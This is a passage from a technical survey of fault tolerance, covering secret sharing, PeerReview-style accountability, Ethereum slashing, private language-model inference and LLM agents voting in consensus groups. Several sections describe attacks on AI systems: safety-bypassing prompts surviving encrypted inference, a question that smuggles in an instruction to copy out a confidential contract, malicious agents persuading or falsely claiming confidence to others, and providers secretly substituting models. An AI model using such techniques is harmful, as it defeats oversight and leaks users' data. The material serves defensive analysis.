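| Fewer than a third | Byzantine | Private channels | Secrecy and a correct result, with no chance of error |
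| Fewer than half | Byzantine | Private channels and broadcast | Secrecy and a correct result, with a tiny chance of error |
| Any number | Byzantine | Cryptographic assumptions | Secrecy, but the protocol may abort without a result |

The first three rows assume a synchronous network and hold against attackers with unlimited computing power.

Ben-Or and colleagues proved the first two rows and showed that both limits are exact in their model. The limit of one half for semi-honest parties matches the multiplication step, which needs 2f + 1 shares to recover a polynomial of degree 2f. Chaum and colleagues independently reached the limit of one third with a method that has an exponentially small chance of error. They attributed this limit to the Byzantine generals problem, since all honest parties must agree on the result.

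A broadcast channel guarantees that every party receives the same message from a sender, which rules out equivocation. Chaum and colleagues wrote that adding one would not let them relax their other requirements. A year later, Rabin and Ben-Or showed in *Verifiable secret sharing and multiparty protocols with honest majority* (1989) that an honest majority is enough if the parties have a broadcast channel. They used a new way to authenticate information without cryptographic assumptions.

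When half or more of the parties may be corrupt, protocols can still protect the honest parties' inputs, but a single corrupt party may be able to stop the calculation, even after learning the result and before the others receive it. Such a protocol suits two companies that want to compare data and can walk away if it fails, but not an aircraft computer, which has to keep producing answers.

### Replacing shares before an attacker collects enough

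Like PBFT without recovery, secret sharing is vulnerable to an attacker who compromises replicas one by one over time. Weekly restarts stop an attacker who needs ten days per replica from controlling two at once. But the attacker can still copy one share on day 10 and another on day 20, and then reconstruct the secret if two shares are enough.

Shamir suggested changing the shares from time to time by choosing a new polynomial with the same value at zero. A dealer who does this has to know the secret, so an attacker could steal it from the dealer's machine. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes an efficient way to renew shares periodically, which the replicas can do jointly without reconstructing the secret.

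Replicas can change their shares without changing the secret by adding shares of zero. Each replica deals out shares of zero using a line with a random slope, and every replica adds what it receives to its old share. In the example, the shares of 5 are 12, 2, 9 and 16. If the random lines add up to 4x, the new shares are 16, 10, 4 and 15. They lie on the line 5 + 11x, so any two of them still give 5. An attacker who combines replica 1's old share, 12, with replica 2's new one, 10, gets 14 and learns nothing from it, because the change in slope was random.

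The replicas must also check that each contribution is a sharing of zero, since a faulty replica could otherwise change the secret. They must erase their old shares, including any in backups. An attacker then has to break into enough replicas within a single period, because shares from one period are useless in the next, as Amir Herzberg explained on a mailing list in November 1995. With weekly renewal, the attacker who needs ten days per replica never holds two shares from the same period.

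### Running a language model on shares

Private inference uses these methods to run an AI model on a prompt that the servers can't read. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a typical design, in which the user splits the prompt between two servers that must not collude. The split is simpler than Shamir's. Each server holds random-looking numbers, and adding the two servers' numbers gives the real values. Because recovery takes both shares, the calculation stops if either server fails, so the design provides secrecy but not fault tolerance.

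If the model's weights are public, the servers can multiply hidden values by them without communicating. Most of the overhead comes from operations other than addition and multiplication by known numbers, such as comparing two values or turning scores into probabilities. A language model repeats these operations in every layer for every token (a word or part of a word).

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) surveyed 62 systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The table gives their figures for the time to produce one token, with projections for models larger than anyone has tested with these systems.

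| System | Method | 7–13 billion parameters | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers, with random material prepared in advance | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | Two parties, combining shares with encryption | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS | One server computing on encrypted data | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

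An ordinary server takes tens of milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model. At PUMA's speed, a 100-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model would take over four and a half hours. SIGMA's times exclude the preparation, in which a trusted dealer generates at least 255 gigabytes of random material for each query. Sending that much data at 9.4 gigabits per second takes more than three and a half minutes, compared with 23 seconds for the calculation.

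These numbers are hard to compare because each system makes different assumptions. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one of 1,891 pairs. NEXUS takes 52 seconds per token instead of 28 minutes if 32 queries share the work. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives PUMA's time as about five minutes per token, whereas the 164 seconds in the table is for the second token, after the system has processed the prompt. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes, little more than half the time in the table.

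Progress continues, but mostly on small models. Ma and colleagues made inference 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on BERT- and GPT-type models. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), which uses encryption instead of secret shares, needed less than 100 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone has run in full under conventional cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion.

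Most of these systems also don't tolerate Byzantine faults, since 55 of the 62 assume that every party follows the protocol. Only four are designed for parties that deviate from it. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated that for BERT-Base, a model with about 110 million parameters, protection against a deviating party raises the prepared material from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes per query and the running time from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds. The increase may be smaller with three servers. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Mosformer, a three-server system that tolerates a deviating party. Once its preparation is done, it runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading systems that assume every party follows the protocol.

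Designs can be much faster if one machine is allowed to see the prompt. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a trusted machine masks the data, sends it to an untrusted one for the large multiplications, checks the results and does the remaining steps itself. With a 72-billion-parameter model and masks prepared in advance, the trusted machine spends only 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token. But an intruder on that machine can read everything, which secret sharing is meant to prevent.

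### When the function itself fails

Hiding the input limits what a corrupt party can do. A compromised PBFT replica can read each request and respond falsely only to the ones that matter to the attacker, but a replica that holds one share receives only random-looking numbers, so it can't read the request or target it based on its contents.

Secure multiparty computation does not protect against an input that makes the computed function F give a harmful answer. Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal in which a trusted party collects the inputs, computes F and returns the results. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm than in the ideal. If F gives a harmful answer on input x, the trusted party returns that answer, and a secure protocol must return it too, because any other answer would be incorrect.

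The four replicas from the earlier example illustrate this. If they multiply a hidden 5 by a hidden 4, the answer should be 20, but arithmetic modulo 17 gives 3. The client receives 3 even though every replica has followed the protocol and all the shares are valid. The result is too large for its format, as a value was on Ariane 5. A larger prime would fix the problem for these inputs, but that means correcting F, and the designer has to know that F needs correcting.

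A prompt that makes a language model ignore its safety rules will still do so when three servers run that model on shares, even though none of them can read the prompt. In 54 of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues surveyed, the private version approximates or modifies the original model, so it may react differently to a particular prompt. But designers make these changes for speed, and there is no reason to expect the changes to remove the weakness.

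Running independently written protocol software on the servers makes it harder to break into several of them. It doesn't protect against a faulty F, because the servers must all compute the same function and there is no second version to outvote it. Secret sharing also doesn't split a task so that no AI copy reads all of it, because the servers together run one model on the whole prompt.

Hiding the input can make a harmful request harder to stop. An operator can't check the request against a blocklist or find it in a log afterwards unless enough servers pool their shares. The servers could run a filter on the shares before they run the model, but this takes more time, and the filter becomes part of F, with weaknesses of its own.

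An attacker can also use F to defeat the protocol's secrecy. Suppose one company contributes a confidential contract, another contributes a question, and a shared model answers the question from the contract. If the question includes an instruction to copy out the whole contract and the model follows it, the protocol will deliver the contract to the second company. No server has leaked anything, and the protocol has worked as defined, because a corrupt party may choose any input. The servers could require a signature on every input, but that would show only who sent the question.

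## Detecting and proving faults instead of masking them

Voting, recovery and secret sharing all try to stop faults from affecting users. Another approach accepts that some faults will do damage, but lets the other machines prove which one was responsible and exclude it. A signature that shows who sent a message can help identify the responsible machine afterwards, although it doesn't prevent harm by itself.

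A system is accountable if its machines eventually expose any machine that breaks the protocol, with evidence that anyone can check, and if a correct machine can always disprove a false accusation. Accountability is most useful when the machines belong to organisations that don't trust one another and could otherwise blame each other after every failure.

### How PeerReview works

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a general system of this kind. In one example, a server with 10 units of storage to lend grants 8 to one client and 5 to another, although the first has returned none. Each client gets a normal reply, so neither can detect the fault alone, but the two signed replies together prove that the server promised 13 units.

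PeerReview collects and checks such evidence as follows:

1. **Log.** Each machine records every message it sends or receives. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash.
2. **Commit.** A machine that sends a message attaches a signed copy of its latest hash, and the receiver replies with one of its own. Each can then prove that the other logged the message.
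3. **Compare.** Each machine has witnesses, other machines that check it. They collect the signed hashes it has sent to anyone and ask for a single log that matches them all. The storage server could keep a separate log for each client, but no single log would match both sets of hashes.
4. **Replay.** The witnesses run a reference copy of the machine's program on the logged inputs and compare the outputs. The program has to be deterministic, so any difference proves a fault.
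5. **Challenge.** If a machine doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the witnesses repeat the demand. Until it answers, the other machines treat it as suspected and can refuse to deal with it.

Any machine can fetch the evidence from the witnesses and check it, so a lying witness can't frame a correct machine.

### Proof, suspicion and faults nobody can see

Equivocation and wrong outputs leave signed messages that no correct machine would have produced, and those messages are proof of the fault. Silence is grounds only for suspicion, because a slow machine or a lost message looks the same as a refusal to answer. A machine is no longer suspected once it answers.

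Some faults leave no usable evidence. Two colluding machines can hide the messages between them, as long as their behaviour towards correct machines looks normal. A faulty weather station can report a gale in a light breeze, and its log will match its signed messages. Exposing it would take outside evidence, such as readings from a second station nearby.

Accountability also can't detect harmful behaviour that the protocol allows. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a shared storage system whose members choose how much space to contribute. If the protocol allows a contribution of zero, a member who contributes nothing has committed no fault.

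### One correct witness is enough, but it may be too late

To mask f Byzantine faults, a replicated service usually needs 3f + 1 replicas. PeerReview needs only that, for each machine, either the machine itself or at least one of its witnesses is correct. In a group of four with three faulty members, the one correct machine can still expose the other three if it is a witness for all of them and they affect it.

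The weakness of this approach is that it detects faults only after they happen. In their tests, Haeberlen and colleagues audited each machine every ten seconds, which gives a faulty machine enough time to delete every copy of a file. They say accountability alone is not enough for faults whose effects cannot be undone, and mention a cash machine paying out money as another example.

Fault detection works better when the damage can be undone. In one test, three faulty machines in a shared email service falsely reported that a stored object did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, the service restored the object from its archive, and later requests succeeded.

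Proof of a fault can also speed up recovery in a group that masks faults. Sousa and colleagues' design needs accusations from f + 1 replicas before it restarts a suspect, because some accusers may be lying. One accuser is enough if it has evidence that everyone can check.

PeerReview's overhead depends on the workload and the number of witnesses. An empty request to a file server took 1.6 milliseconds instead of 0.08, mostly because of signatures. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, since each server also had to replay the work of two others. Servers could almost reach their normal speed during short bursts of traffic by postponing audits, but they would detect faults later. In the email service, five witnesses per machine raised network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

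Guaranteed detection also scales poorly. If a tenth of the machines may be faulty, each machine needs as many witnesses as there are faulty machines, and traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could scale to about 130 machines on home broadband.

Accepting a tiny risk of missing a fault raises the limit to more than 10,000 machines. If a tenth of the machines are faulty, ten randomly chosen witnesses are all faulty with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. With 10,000 machines, the chance that any of them has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million.

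### Conflicting decisions expose a third of the voters

A consensus protocol with signed votes can provide some of this evidence without separate witnesses. In a group of 3f + 1 replicas, any two quorums of 2f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, which rules out conflicting decisions as long as at most f replicas are faulty. If two conflicting decisions appear in the same view, every shared member must have signed votes for both. The two sets of votes therefore prove that at least f + 1 replicas, more than a third of the group, are faulty. This property is called accountable safety.

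The evidence is harder to find when the decisions come from different views. Suppose replicas 1 and 2 in a group of four are faulty. In view 0, replicas 0, 1 and 2 sign commit messages for the withdrawal as request 57, and replica 0 executes it. Replica 1 then becomes primary and collects reports from itself and replicas 2 and 3. Replicas 1 and 2 leave the withdrawal out of their reports, so replica 3 accepts the interest payment as request 57 instead.

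No replica has voted for two requests in the same view, but replicas 1 and 2 signed commit messages for the withdrawal and later signed reports that omitted it, which no correct replica would do. Replica 3 has the reports because the new primary had to send them with its proposal. Together with the earlier commit messages, the reports prove that replicas 1 and 2 are faulty.

### Small details decide whether proof exists

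*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines how many culprits various protocols can expose after correct replicas reach conflicting decisions. All the protocols in the table are safe with up to f faults. HotStuff is a successor to PBFT that needs less communication to change views, and Algorand is a blockchain protocol that picks a new random committee for each step.

| Protocol, with n = 3f + 1 | Records needed from correct replicas | Culprits it can prove |
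|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signatures | 1 | f + 1 |
| PBFT with authentication codes | No number is enough | 0 |
| HotStuff, if votes name the view of the earlier certificate they rely on | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, if votes contain only a hash of that certificate | f + 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, if votes contain neither | 2f | 1 |
| Algorand | No number is enough | 0 |

The authentication codes that made PBFT fast don't let a receiver prove to anyone else who sent a message, because the receiver has the same key as the sender and could have made up the code itself.

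In Algorand, attackers can break safety by withholding votes. A correct replica that changes its vote because it received too few votes looks the same as a faulty replica that pretends it didn't receive enough.

Even the best protocols in the table guarantee proof of who was at fault only while at most 2f replicas are faulty. With 2f + 1, the faulty replicas can form a quorum alone and withhold the messages needed for that proof from everyone else. Sheng and colleagues proved that no synchronous protocol with only 2f + 1 replicas can expose more than one culprit.

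Designers can also add accountability to protocols that tolerate only crashes. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) shows how to modify Raft so that an audit can identify replicas that caused conflicting decisions. A single Byzantine replica can still break the modified protocol, but an audit may expose it.

None of these guarantees covers liveness. If more than a third of the replicas stop responding, the group can no longer reach decisions, and nobody can prove which replicas stopped on purpose.

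### Slashing in Ethereum

Ethereum attaches a financial penalty to this kind of proof. Vitalik Buterin and Virgil Griffith proposed the underlying rules in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (2017). Each vote links a justified checkpoint to a later one. A validator must not cast two different votes for the same target height, or a vote whose span surrounds that of one of its other votes.

These two rules are enough for accountable safety. Suppose two-thirds of the stake votes for the link from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 6, which makes checkpoint 5 final. If a rival branch also justifies a checkpoint at height 5 or 6, at least a third of the stake must have voted twice for the same height. The rival branch could avoid this only by jumping from height 4 or lower to height 7 or higher. A vote for that jump surrounds the vote from 5 to 6, so at least a third of the stake breaks the second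 rule. According to *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), researchers have verified this theorem with the proof checker Coq.

Ethereum validators had 43.8 million ETH at stake at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). Finalising two conflicting checkpoints would therefore expose validators with at least a third of that stake, 14.6 million ETH, to slashing.

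How much a validator loses depends on how many others Ethereum slashes around the same time. Since the Pectra upgrade, the immediate penalty has been only 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, down from 1/32, under the specification in Ethereum's *Electra*. A second penalty follows 18 days later. eth2book's *Slashing* gives it as

min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's stake, T is the total stake, and S is the stake of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after. If S is 1% of the total, a validator with 32 ETH loses another 0.96 ETH. If S is 10%, it loses 9.6 ETH, and if S is a third or more, it loses everything.

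This correlation penalty is meant to be ruinously large for a coordinated attack but small for an isolated mistake. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* adds that a large operator is likely to repeat the same mistake across all its validators, even if they look separate. The penalty therefore also gives operators a reason to avoid the software and suppliers that most others use.

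In practice, slashing has mostly punished accidents. On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators run by the company Ankr. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) explains that during maintenance, Ankr mistakenly started a second system with the same signing keys, and the two systems cast conflicting votes. Even at the maximum of 2,048 ETH each, the validators would have held less than 80,000 ETH combined, so the correlation penalty would have taken less than 1% of each one's stake.

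By mid-2026, Ethereum had slashed 573 validators in 151 incidents, according to Rated's *Slashings*. eth2book attributes every known case but one to operators who ran the same keys on two machines. A spare machine meant to improve reliability can thus produce conclusive evidence of equivocation, but that evidence doesn't show whether the equivocation was intentional.

### When the auditor has the same flaw

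Slashing detects contradictory votes but not incorrect ones. On Holesky, validators that had voted for the invalid branch therefore risked slashing only when they left it. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* analyses this trap in detail.

Replaying a log can detect a wrong output only if the reference program produces the right one. If a program returns a wrong answer on some input and the witnesses use the same program as their reference, the replay will give the same wrong answer and the audit will find no fault in the machine. An input that crashes the program will also crash the witnesses' copies. An audit of Ariane 5's inertial unit using the unit's own software would have hit the same conversion error.

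Witnesses that run a different implementation can catch such flaws. Haeberlen and colleagues mention this as an unexpected benefit of PeerReview in systems with several implementations of one protocol. But a mismatch shows only that the two programs differ, so someone still has to work out which is wrong.

### Checking which language model a provider ran

Companies that sell access to a language model could save money by secretly running a cheaper one or by storing its weights less precisely. They can also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. As in PeerReview, a customer could rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the outputs. This would test whether the provider ran the promised model, not whether the model's answer was right.

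A mismatch between outputs doesn't prove a fault, because inference (running a model to produce output) is rarely deterministic. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

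Special software can remove this variation when the hardware is fixed, but providers use many kinds of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how far an output departs from the reference. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the server adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the customer agree on the seed that generates the random numbers, the customer can repeat the choice. More than 98% of tokens then match. For the rest, the customer calculates how far the total for the provider's token fell below the highest total, and compares the average shortfall with that of honest runs.

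With 300 tokens, this method almost perfectly distinguished models with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit originals. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method also withstood an attack that defeated a simpler test. In that attack, the provider adjusted the randomness of a degraded model until its average token probabilities looked normal.

However, the result depends on which differences the customer accepts as honest. For one model, a standard software library produced deviations about as large as a deliberate reduction in precision, so the researchers left that library out of their main baseline. A high score is statistical evidence of a fault, which is weaker than two contradictory signatures.

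Customers who can't get the seed or run the model themselves have fewer options. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by their answers to factual questions near the limits of their knowledge, but a failed test shows only that a service differs from a reference service under the conditions tested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably detects model substitution by a determined adversary. Trusted hardware can certify which program and weights it is running, and the paper describes it as a stronger safeguard, but providers have to install it.

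A provider could also prove mathematically that it ran the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model, or about three days for a 100-token answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the overhead by checking only a small random sample of requests, on the grounds that a provider gains little unless it cheats often. If a provider cheats on 5% of requests, checking 100 at random has a 99.4% chance of catching it. But an attacker inside the provider may need to alter only one important answer. If only one request in a million is altered, 100 random checks have a 0.01% chance of including it.

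## Language-model agents as members of a consensus group

The replicas in a consensus group normally run conventional software. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed or tested groups whose members are AI models. Most use language models as agents, which work in several steps and exchange messages or use tools. In some designs, the models only supply answers, and ordinary software counts the votes. In others, the models negotiate in plain text and determine when they have agreed.

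### A vote among driving modules

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose running 3f + 1 AI modules in parallel. Each module receives the same input and proposes an answer or action. A consensus layer, which can be a simple voter or a full protocol such as PBFT, turns the proposals into one decision. The modules can influence each other only through this layer. To keep one flaw from affecting all the modules, deVadoss and Artzt recommend using different designs, training data and suppliers.

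According to deVadoss and Artzt, "agreement on a correct outcome" is assured as long as a majority of the modules are correct. But PBFT needs more than two-thirds of them to be correct. The larger problem is that nobody can tell from the votes whether the majority is right.

Their own driving example illustrates this. Four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and vote to continue, while one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car continues. The example assumes the object is a bag. If it were a person and the four misclassified it, the votes would be the same and the car would still continue.

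One of the two possible errors is also much worse than the other, and a majority vote does not reflect this. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, and suppose that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for a bag. Continuing then has an expected harm of 1,000p and braking has an expected harm of 1 − p, so the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.1%. A single report of a person from a reasonably good module could easily justify a higher probability than that.

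deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge elsewhere that a majority rule can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects, and suggest requiring unanimity for very sensitive actions. But if the car needed unanimity to continue, an attacker who controlled one module could stop it at will. Someone has to choose the threshold by weighing the two errors, and the fault bound does not help with that choice.

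*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar problem in managing computer infrastructure. If an authorised leader proposes a command that deletes the only usable backup, PBFT can replicate that command correctly. The paper proposes having a quorum judge whether a command is safe before it runs. This helps only if enough judges recognise the danger.

### Why a language model makes an awkward replica

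State machine replication relies on correct replicas giving identical replies, but the output of language models is usually partly random. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) argues that forcing language-model replicas into identical states is impractical, and that rejecting every difference would stall the group.

Randomness can also undermine PBFT's liveness, which depends on correct replicas accepting any valid proposal. If one of four AI modules is faulty and silent, a good proposal from a correct leader needs approval from both of the other correct modules to reach a quorum of three. If each independently approves with 90% probability, about one good proposal in five fails.

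A group can instead compare the meaning of answers, but this is hard to do reliably. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu and colleagues (2026) represented each answer as a vector, so that similar answers point in similar directions. They accepted answers within 0.65 radians of a central one. A tenth of honest answers lay more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre, while 90% of the subtler attacks, which kept the honest verdict but corrupted the reasoning, fell within the limit. Restricting agents to a stricter output format reduced the scatter among honest answers about twentyfold, so attacks stood out more.

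Honest agents with the same evidence can also reach different verdicts, which attackers can exploit. In one case that Xu and colleagues describe, five honest agents judged the evidence for a claim "insufficient" and three voted "support". Two malicious agents also voted "support", which created a tie, and the published tie-break rule favoured that verdict. The protocol therefore certified the honest minority's view, even though two faulty agents out of ten is within the fault bound. Requiring the winning verdict to have a clear lead fixed the flaw.

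### Agents left to agree by themselves

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50, with nothing at stake. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, each agent broadcast a proposal with a justification, read the others' proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

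Of 600 runs without malicious agents, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The rate also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Most failures were liveness failures, in which the group ran out of time. Warning the agents that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

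A simple protocol in which each agent announces its starting number and everyone adopts the smallest would have succeeded every time in these runs. The agents could exchange all the information this requires, but the prompts gave them no such rule and they did not reliably find one.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones. Success fell further, again mainly because of timeouts. The attackers were weak by Byzantine standards because they used a single strategy and had to send everyone the same message. Everyone would therefore see the same list, so the smallest-number rule would still produce agreement, although the number might come from an attacker. Neiger's bound implies that no protocol for nine agents can rule out choosing an attacker's number when there are 51 possible numbers, but this limit does not explain the timeouts.

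### Putting a conventional rule around the agents

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. The malicious agents tried to split the group by pushing some proposals up and others down. The researchers then added a filter from classical consensus theory. With B malicious agents, ordinary software removes the B lowest and B highest proposals before each honest agent sees the rest.

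With two malicious agents, groups without the filter agreed in 0% to 80% of trials, depending on how random the models' output was, while groups with the filter agreed in every trial. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the filter also restored agreement to about 100% in a larger set.

The filter kept working even when more than a third of the agents were malicious, which shows how easy the attack was to stop. The attackers did not know about the filter and proposed extreme numbers, which it is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could propose numbers within the honest range. If honest proposals run from 10 to 40, an attacker who alternates between 15 and 35 may pass the filter and keep the group from agreeing.

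Classical theory covers such attackers because it combines the filter with a fixed averaging rule that provably brings honest values together. In this experiment, a language model chose the next number, so the proof does not apply. The filter also raised agreement from 60% to 100% when no agent was malicious, so some of its benefit probably comes from showing the agents a smaller set of numbers that are closer together.

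Answers to real questions need a different rule, because agents may change their minds for good reasons. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, then read each other's reasoning and answer 13, 17 and 13, which changes the majority answer from 17 to 13. The paper's protocol, Aegean, accepts an answer only after support for it has remained stable, and then cancels any unfinished work. It answered 1.2 to 20 times as fast as existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5% of theirs. But the only faulty agents it tolerates are those that stop working, and it assumes that agents that read several solutions will match the best one, which a malicious agent would try to prevent.

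Language models are better at designing protocols than these games suggest. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that designed and programmed a new consensus protocol and produced a computer-checked proof of its safety, all in about 24 hours. The protocol belongs to a family that tolerates crashes, and the proof does not cover liveness. The agents relied on a library of known techniques and reusable proofs, and the researchers conclude that human experts are still essential. Once written, such a protocol runs as ordinary software, so its guarantees do not depend on how well agents improvise.

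### Tests with stronger models

The number games used small models, and results with larger models are better but uneven. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families in groups without malicious agents. In the easier task, four agents, each with one private fact about the coming week, plan staffing for three roles. In the harder task, six agents must also notice that two facts describe the same contract and that another contract has been cancelled.

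A run succeeds if the median answer is within one worker of the correct number for every role and the agents' answers differ by at most one worker. The table shows how many of 40 runs succeeded when agents shared explanations.

| Model | Combining facts | Reconciling facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 21 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 39 | 40 |
| Claude Opus | 40 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 |
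| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 5 |

In the harder task, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but the agents disagreed in 72 of those 164. Gao had told the agents that the median would count as the decision and never asked them to agree, so the low scores do not show that these models would fail to agree if instructed to. The models were also set to low reasoning effort.

### Deciding whose answer counts

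Some designs give more weight to agents that seem more reliable. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which agents adopt answers from more confident neighbours, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. Agents either state their own confidence or have it measured by a probe that reads the model's internal activity. With the probe, fully connected groups answered every question correctly even when six of seven agents were "Byzantine".

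This does not overturn the one-third bound. The six "Byzantine" agents ran a weaker model, and each task had ten questions selected because stronger models usually answered them correctly and weaker ones did not. The weaker agents made mistakes but did not lie about their confidence. The probe was also trained on examples of right and wrong answers, so it worked as an outside test of correctness.

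Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when malicious agents claim complete confidence. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol worked on competition mathematics alongside three malicious agents. With confidence weighting, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. The researchers' own method kept it at 93%. In this method, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to three that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest.

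Even the better method did worse than no discussion, because the four honest agents were all correct at the start and an immediate majority vote would have scored 100%. The attack was also simple. The malicious agents returned a weaker model's answers and did not tailor their arguments to the honest agents.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, divide the agents into workers, which answer independently, and evaluators, which score every answer on five criteria. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme scores can't move this point far. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

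This method chose the correct answer to 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, compared with 64 and 50 for two simulated voting rules. The evaluators included much stronger models than the workers, which probably accounts for some of the gain. In a separate example, the system withstood six malicious evaluators alongside eight honest ones but failed when a seventh was added, even though the honest evaluators were still a majority. The malicious workers inserted advertisements and changed numbers, which makes bad answers fairly easy to spot. Jo and Park did not test answers written to manipulate the evaluators, and every evaluator would read such an answer.

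### Persuasion as a fault that spreads

In a conventional protocol, a correct replica checks, stores and counts each message according to fixed rules, so the designer can analyse the ways a false message could mislead it. A language model reads a message with the same process that produces its own answer, so a false argument from one faulty agent can change the votes of other agents and make them faulty too.

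Suppose a group of four tolerates one fault and has one malicious agent. If that agent has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of the three others, it has a 27% chance of persuading at least one. The group then has at least two wrong votes, more than it can tolerate, although the attacker broke into only one machine.

Agents can spread errors without being malicious. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three honest agents a false passage. They compared a debate among the three with a majority vote over three separate answers, one of which was based on the same passage. Debate was never significantly better than voting, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate for all three models tested. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than other dissenters, but it disagreed more often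 and so had more chances to change the other agents' answers.

Debate did improve accuracy over voting, by up to 24 percentage points, when two or all three agents had read the false passage. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable also improved accuracy, by up to 18 points under voting. In Berdoz and colleagues' number game, however, a warning about other agents made agreement less likely.

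Persuasion also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debates among three copies of a model with runs in which each copy reconsidered its answer alone. Debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, and its accuracy was at most about one point better than that of a vote. By their measure, three debating agents provided little more than one independent opinion.

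Many of the copies settled on a new answer before producing any reasoning. When the researchers forced copies of one model to answer immediately after reading the others' messages, the forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when a copy reconsidered alone. A stated record of past accuracy also influenced the copies more than professional status did, and a malicious agent could invent such a record.

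The danger is greater when agents can take actions as well as answer questions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent in a company's system can exploit the other agents' trust to compromise the whole network.

A group can prevent persuasion by collecting every vote before the agents read each other's messages. This works well when each agent has all the information it needs, as in the mathematics test, but badly when the information is divided among them. In Gao's easier staffing task, groups succeeded in 220 of 240 runs when agents shared their explanations, but in only 8 of 240 when they shared just their numbers.

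## Identical AI copies and one adversarial input

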